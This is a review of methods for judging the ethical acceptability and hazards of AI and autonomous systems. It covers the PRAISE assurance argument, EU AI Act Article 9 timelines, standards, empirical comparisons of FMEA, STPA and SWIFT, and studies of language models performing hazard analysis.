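HSE traces its framework for tolerable risk to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk" and that HSE publish guidelines on which the public could comment. HSE later consulted on extending the framework beyond nuclear power and received over 150 mostly favourable responses. But a general consultation cannot show what risks residents of a particular care home would accept from a robot.

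Experts are better placed to estimate how often a detector misses wheelchair users, but they cannot determine from their expertise how much extra danger wheelchair users should accept for other people's convenience. The people affected should see the estimates and then have a say in that decision. Some, such as young children and passing pedestrians, will need representatives.

### An argument for ethical acceptability

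After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases, which are structured arguments that an installation is safe enough to operate. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to ethics. Its template, PRAISE, supports the claim that using a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use it.

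| Principle | Claim | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | The system benefits identified groups | Benefits matrix |
| Non-maleficence | It causes no unjustified harm | Residual risk matrix |
| Respect for human autonomy | It does not unduly limit people's control | Human autonomy matrix |
| Justice | Benefits, risks and limits on control are fairly distributed | All three matrices |

A fifth principle, transparency, supports the others by making sure that people can check the claims.

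In this argument, human control requires both *physical control*, such as a way to stop a malfunctioning taxi, and *rational control*. Rational control means that the system does not deceive or manipulate people, that they can give informed consent, and that the system responds to considerations they would endorse. For example, a woman riding alone at night might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party.

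Porter and colleagues break fairness down into three tasks:

- Developers remove unacceptable combinations of roles. No group may bear only risk, and those who bear risk for minimal benefit must get more benefit or compensation. Taxi drivers who may lose their jobs could be offered retraining.
- They check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities, for instance by leaving poorer residents further from affordable transport.
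- Specialists and affected people, or their representatives, discuss what remains. They move between their judgements about the case, ethical principles, and technical or legal facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to make an "unpalatable" compromise. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium.

If developers cannot remove the unacceptable combinations, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that they should not deploy the system.

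### From hazard log to claim

A *hazard log* is a running record of each hazard, its causes, its safeguards and the evidence that they work. A team can use its log to fill in the residual risk matrix. This invented example follows one hazard for a taxi service:

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard log, first test | The taxi drives towards a wheelchair user it has not detected. The training data contain few wheelchair users, and the detector missed 8 in 200 (4%) |
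| Hazard log, after retraining | The detector misses 3 in 600 (0.5%). At 95% confidence the true rate is below about 1.3%, within the limit of 1.5% |
| Non-maleficence claim | The team has assessed the hazard's likelihood and severity, reduced the risk, and will monitor it in use |
| Residual risk matrix | Wheelchair users still face more risk than people on foot, whom the detector misses 0.2% of the time |
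| Benefits matrix | Wheelchair users get no benefit: they cannot board the taxis, and the streets are no safer or cleaner for them |
| Justice claim | Not supported, because one group bears risk without any benefit |

An ordinary safety case could end at the third row, with the hazard under control. To support the justice claim, the company might add ramps and ask wheelchair users whether they accept the remaining difference in risk. The team would also have to reopen the log whenever it retrained the detector.

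A team can use AMLAS, the York guidance on machine learning, to produce the evidence for the first rows. The team defines the component's role and safety requirements, then builds an argument from evidence about the data, training, testing and installation. Here it would check that the training data included enough wheelchair users, and test the detector on images not used in training. This evidence could show that the detector meets the 1.5% limit, but not that the limit is fair.

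### Trials and objections

Porter and colleagues illustrated PRAISE with an imaginary taxi service and left real cases to later work. They proposed judging the method by whether teams can use it, whether it reveals issues that other methods miss, and whether it leads to changes that make a system fairer.

In 2023 members of the same York group published interim findings from a real case, an AI system called Dora that telephones patients to follow up their care. The analysis drew attention to risks to clinicians, especially to their professional autonomy, which a study of patient safety alone could have missed. This supports the claim that the pattern can reveal new issues. But the pattern's developers took part and the study didn't compare it with another method, so we can't tell how much PRAISE added.

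In 2025 the group followed this with the BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded"), which combines the ethics argument with AMLAS and a safety argument for the whole system. Its examples illustrate how the parts fit together but do not test whether the resulting decisions are better.

Porter and colleagues answer several objections to ethical principles, including Luke Munn's charge that they are meaningless, isolated from engineering and toothless. They reply that the PRAISE framework defines its terms, allows for trade-offs and draws on engineering evidence. Their answer on enforcement is weaker because it relies on regulators eventually adopting such frameworks.

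Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no settled way to measure psychological harm, lost privacy or limits on autonomy, or to set tolerable levels for them. Their matrices can be used to record this uncertainty, but the people discussing the system still have to decide how much of it to accept.

The standard of agreement is also ambiguous. It could mean that participants "could not reasonably reject" the decision, which depends on what they *ought* to accept. It could also mean that discussion continues until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise, which gives each participant something close to a veto. A taxi company could use that veto to protect its profits. Porter and colleagues want strong representation for vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion fair, but that person would have considerable power to decide whose objections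 are reasonable.

The result also depends on how a team groups people. If wheelchair users were counted only as "pedestrians", cleaner air elsewhere in the city could hide the fact that they received no benefit. The team must also decide whom to count beyond the people on the street. Porter and colleagues ask whether to include miners who extract the minerals for a system's chips, workers who label its data, and future generations, but do not settle the question.

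Finally, people who write a case for a system may overlook evidence against it. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An ethics case needs reviewers who are rewarded for finding such mistakes.

### What the law requires

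Under EU and British data protection law, organisations must assess high-risk uses of personal data and plan measures to protect people's rights. These duties already applied in 2025, when Menon and Rainer stated that no law required developers to show they had dealt with ethical hazards. Their statement was too sweeping, although no general duty covered ethical hazards.

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. They must consider foreseeable misuse, test against limits set in advance, and reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable".

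This duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it and changed which products it covers:

| System | Does Article 9 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, welfare eligibility and emergency triage | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI medical devices that need outside assessment | Yes, though the Commission may limit duties that device law already covers equally well | 2 August 2028 |
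| Factory machinery | No; the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | No; future vehicle rules must take the Act's requirements into account | No single date |

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool sold in November 2027 without its provider ever having to meet Article 9.

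The rules for medical devices may change again. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess these devices, notes that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly. But Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework.

Article 9 will not cover every ethical hazard. It applies only to high-risk systems. Ari's loneliness detector would probably count as one because the Act lists emotion recognition, but a robot that only gives medication reminders might not. Even when the article applies, it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Discrimination and loss of privacy fit within it more easily than a child's dependence on a soothing toy, because they involve fundamental rights.

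Article 9 also leaves open what "acceptable" means and gives affected people no part in deciding. In practice, the provider makes the first judgement. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, criticised an earlier draft on similar grounds and called for guidance from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected. A provider could use PRAISE to justify its judgement, but the Act does not require this.

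Since July 2026, the Act has allowed more developers and users of AI to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must protect the sensitive data and later delete it. This partly addresses the worry, raised in Rismani and colleagues' interviews, that companies cannot protect groups they cannot identify.

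### What standards add

Standards are usually voluntary, but a law or contract can make them compulsory. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. It can use another method, but must then show that the method complies. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems partly because these standards were late.

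ISO 14971, the main risk management standard for medical devices, defines harm as ISO/IEC's general guide does, so bias matters if it can lead to injury or damage. Under BS/AAMI 34971, the 2023 guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, manufacturers should consider bias as a possible source of hazards. The standard clearly covers an oximeter that gives falsely reassuring readings for patients with dark skin, but a device that treats one group disrespectfully without affecting their health would be harder to include.

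The car industry's ISO/PAS 8800 is similarly limited to AI errors that could make a vehicle unsafe. It calls for training and test data that represent the conditions the vehicle will meet. A detector that misses children more often than adults is therefore a safety problem under the standard. If a car stops less readily for disabled pedestrians but never endangers them, a team would have to base its objection on something else, such as discrimination law or a voluntary ethics case.

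## How completely the methods find hazards

A decision to accept the remaining risk covers only the hazards that somebody has listed. In the taxi example, the hazard log had a row for wheelchair users because a team had thought of them. Without that row, the company could have met every limit in the log and still endangered wheelchair users.

### Three things to measure

*Completeness* is the share of a system's hazards that an analysis finds. *Repeatability* is the extent to which two teams using the same method on the same system find the same hazards. *Usefulness* is whether the findings lead to a better design. An analysis can do well on one of these and badly on another. Two teams might write identical lists that both omit the worst hazard, or a team might find nearly every hazard but too late to improve the design, because a manager has already fixed the launch date.

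Measuring completeness requires a full list of hazards, and nobody has one. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, points out that physical hazards missed by an analysis are discovered only through incidents, often years later, and that companies tend to keep their incident records private. Many ethical hazards, such as bias in a hiring tool, don't produce incidents.

The lack of a full list also affects the other two measures. To measure the overlap between two lists, someone has to decide whether "erosion of confidence" on one is the same hazard as "dehumanisation" on the other. A large overlap could also mean that both teams stopped at the obvious hazards. To measure usefulness, researchers would have to know which harms a changed design had prevented. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as pooled lists, incident reports and participants' opinions.

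### Comparing methods on the same system

Few analysts try more than one method. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used one method and 12 used two. Rismani and colleagues' image-generator study involved machine learning, but the comparisons below did not examine learned components, except possibly the emergency-braking comparison.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis once, on three different systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements that each group wrote:

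| Method | Average share of requirements ("recall") | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |

Recall here is a share of the requirements the groups wrote, whereas it normally means the share of everything there is to find. The three figures add up to exactly 100%, which would happen only if no two groups wrote the same requirement or if the researchers counted duplicates separately. Either way, the column shows which lists were longest. The students wrote 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA and took 23% longer.

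*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) matched individual hazards instead. One author applied STPA to a car's forward collision avoidance system and listed 22 hazards. Another applied FMEA and listed 21, of which 13 matched entries in the STPA list. The STPA analyst missed the other eight, including failures to switch between automatic and manual braking, which shared the highest priority number in the FMEA. This is a counterexample to Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find.

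The FMEA analyst also missed hazards. Sulaman and colleagues count nine in their summary but list 11 in their detailed comparison, because two STPA entries each covered two FMEA entries. Neither analyst recorded a human error, although the system relies partly on a driver responding to a warning. Each method had only one analyst, so the differences could come from the analysts as easily as from the methods.

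Sun and Li (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, considered the three main methods and functional resonance analysis (FRAM) for automatic emergency braking in self-driving vehicles. They set out to judge how applicable the methods were, not how many hazards each would miss.

### Estimating what two teams missed

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) estimated how many risks there were at London clinics for patients who take the blood thinner warfarin. They adapted a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, which is to mark one catch, release it and count the marked fish in a second catch. One team of five used SWIFT, a what-if method with guide words, and listed 61 risks, while a matched team used a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72.

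If partial matches count as half, the FMEA team found 37% of the SWIFT team's risks. If the 72 risks it found were also 37% of all the risks, the total would be 72 ÷ 0.37, or about 195. A correction for small samples lowers this to 190. Together the teams listed about 110 risks, or 58% of that estimate.

The calculation assumes that every risk is equally easy to find, but obvious risks are more likely to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Both teams also worked from the same diagram, which stopped at the boundaries of the service. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but both lists largely omitted it.

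The study cannot show which method is better, because the FMEA team had six hours and the SWIFT team had two. But none of the 12 risks the FMEA team rated most serious had a full match on the SWIFT list, so the misses included serious risks.

Incident reports provide an independent check on a hazard analysis. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared 22 reported incidents with two hospital teams' FMEAs of two antibiotics. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the incidents. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which a HAZOP team would probably have found by applying the guide word NO to "give the dose".

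### Different people, same method

Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two groups used FMEA on the same process. The groups described its steps similarly but identified only a few of the same risks, and they rated the severity of those differently. Scores also vary within teams. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy, staff members separately scored 34 failures. For half of the failures, the staff's ratings of severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale.

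In the Fairness Hazard Analysis evaluation, a small test of repeatability for ethical hazards, two analysts working separately agreed on fewer than half of the hazards. Siddique considers some disagreement legitimate because experienced engineers divide up a system in different ways.

There is less evidence that the methods are useful. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, and another method might have found the same defects.

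### Language models as analysts

Language models made many errors in hazard analysis in two studies cited by Siddique. *Can Large Language Models Automate the HAZOP Process Without Human Intervention?* (2025) evaluated four leading models and found that only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. In a 2024 study of STPA by Charalampidou and colleagues, about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote needed correction by experts.

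*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, against the work of certified car-safety engineers. All 3,000 cases concern one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force when it should not. Given the traffic situation, a model had to describe the hazardous event, identify the people at risk and rate the risk.

When given a few worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for explaining how the malfunction would lead to the hazardous event in that situation. The models often left out an important detail of the scenario, so a plausible description could still be wrong about how the accident would happen.

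The models were also poor at rating risk. ISO 26262 classifies hazardous events by severity, exposure and how easily people could avoid the harm. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives each class equal weight. The most dangerous mistake is to put a hazard that needs special safety measures in the class that needs none. The models did this with 41.0% of such hazards when asked for written reasoning, compared with 14.9% when not.

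Later models may do better. But this test provides little evidence about completeness, because the models were given the malfunction and did not have to find it.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses ordinary software to prevent omissions. For every command in an STPA, the tool creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action, and the language model must fill the slot or explain why that type doesn't apply. However, the model also writes the control structure, so a controller it leaves out gets no slots. Models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, but a longer list may only mean that the model divided the commands more finely.

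The researchers also applied STPA to the tool itself. The dangers they describe include citing a safety standard that doesn't exist, writing a constraint too vague to test, and keeping no record of which prompt produced an entry. They wrote 29 principles to guard against such failures, then had models analyse the tool's design. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26 of the principles, and a weaker pair recovered 15. Because the test compared the models' findings only with the researchers' own list, it could not reveal anything the researchers had missed.

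Even comparing two models' lists was difficult. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. Tetteh and colleagues then matched entries by shared words, but matching them by meaning raised the agreement on most kinds of entry by 43 to 61 percentage points. A study of repeatability could understate agreement in the same way.

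### How AI help could narrow the search

Companies usually have an engineer review what a model has written. Siddique argues that this makes the engineer less likely to think of anything else, an effect called the *competence shadow*, for four reasons:

- Engineers look for the kinds of hazard already on the AI's list.
- They spend most of their time checking its entries instead of searching for new ones.
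- They doubt a hazard they have found if the AI did not find it.
- Managers shorten the analysis because the draft took only minutes.

Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. Siddique assumes that the four effects leave the engineer with 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of the ability to find what the AI missed. Multiplied together, these come to about 10%. The engineer therefore finds 10% of 85%, or about 9%, of the missing hazards, and the combined result is 65% + 9% × 35%, or 68%. The same approach gives these figures for other ways of working:

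| Way of working | Calculated share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer without AI | 85% |
| AI writes a draft and one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Engineer does the analysis and AI handles only formatting and similar tasks | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then merge their lists | 88% |
| One engineer finishes a list, then the AI suggests additions | 90% |

Siddique did not test the theory on people, and says nobody has measured these effects in safety engineering. The supporting evidence comes from other fields. In one experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities.

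The figures also depend on how the formulas treat time. The 90% in the last row assumes that the engineer has full time for the first list. If managers cut that time to the same 60%, the result falls to 67%, no better than reviewing a draft. The paper also contains an arithmetical error. It says that reviewing a draft does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of the hazards, but its own formula gives 84%. Having engineers write their own list first still seems sensible, provided they get enough time.

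### From hazards to safeguards

Hong and colleagues want developers without safety training to use language models throughout STPA, with people making the important decisions. In their trail-app example, GPT-4o helped list 145 losses for 20 groups of people, then suggested hazards for all of them in a few minutes for under $2.

The model then proposed 10 to 15 safeguards per hazard. The researchers selected and merged some of them, drew a control structure that included them, and used STPA's last two steps to look for flaws. They found that their new monitoring dashboard would achieve little unless someone was assigned to check it.

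The example also shows how much the analysis depends on human selection. One of the 50 merged hazards was that the app might recommend trails in dangerous conditions, but the researchers designed safeguards for three others: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring and users' inability to withdraw consent. To improve personalisation, the model suggested connecting users' social media or fitness accounts, which could create a privacy hazard. The paper is a position paper with an illustrative example, and the researchers did not compare the results with those of human analysts.

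### What AI teams say stops them

For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who work on complex systems, advise companies about them or teach AI engineering. All eight thought it was important to consider hazards, but only one described a formal process that their company tracked.

Outside regulated industries, companies had little incentive to analyse hazards, and some avoided looking for them in case a written record made them culpable. One participant had tried to introduce a new method at a company that liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the schedule. Another said the work never ends because the product has changed by the time the team finishes its review. Teams tracked hazards in spreadsheets that they had to update by hand, and one company refused to pay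 for specialised software.

Teams also left out people with relevant knowledge. One team excluded a designer "because he doesn't have AI in his title", and some engineers withheld details from safety staff whom they considered insufficiently technical. This is a serious loss when looking for ethical hazards, since a designer may know more than the engineers about what users expect. One company took a better approach and paid a bonus to employees who had reported a potential failure that later occurred.

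Martelaro and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and approached 37 people to get eight interviews, so the sample probably favours people who already care about safety. But lack of time is also a problem in hospitals, where FMEA is well established. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 topics over six months, completed eight assessments, and dropped seven of the other topics because participants had no time.

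### An experiment that would test guide words

The EHAZOP workshops had no comparison group. An experiment could supply one as follows:

1. Researchers recruit people like those who would live or work with the robot, and randomly assign them to teams of five.
2. They randomly assign each team to use guide words or to hold an open discussion. A third set of teams could simply read the hazards in BS 8611.
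3. Every team gets the same robot, the same description, an equally experienced facilitator and the same amount of time.
4. An assistant rewrites all the hazards in one style, so that raters cannot tell which method produced them.
5. Two raters, working separately, decide which entries describe the same hazard, whether each is realistic and how serious it is.

The raters should report how closely their decisions agreed before they discussed them. When Potts and colleagues first matched their two lists, the raters' agreement was only 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

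The number of teams matters more than the number of people, because members of a team influence each other. If teams in open discussion find ten realistic hazards on average, with a standard deviation of three, and guide words raise the average to 13, researchers would need about 17 teams for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With teams of five, that is 170 people for the two main groups, compared with 18 in total in the two EHAZOP workshops. Detecting an improvement half as large would take about four times as many teams.

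Researchers could partly make up for the missing full list of hazards by choosing a robot already on sale, withholding its complaint record from the teams, and counting how many of the complaints each team foresaw. To test usefulness, they could give the teams' lists to designers who don't know which method produced them, and have independent raters judge the changes the designers make. If the guide-word teams did no better on either measure, a company could instead spend the time on a second discussion with different people.
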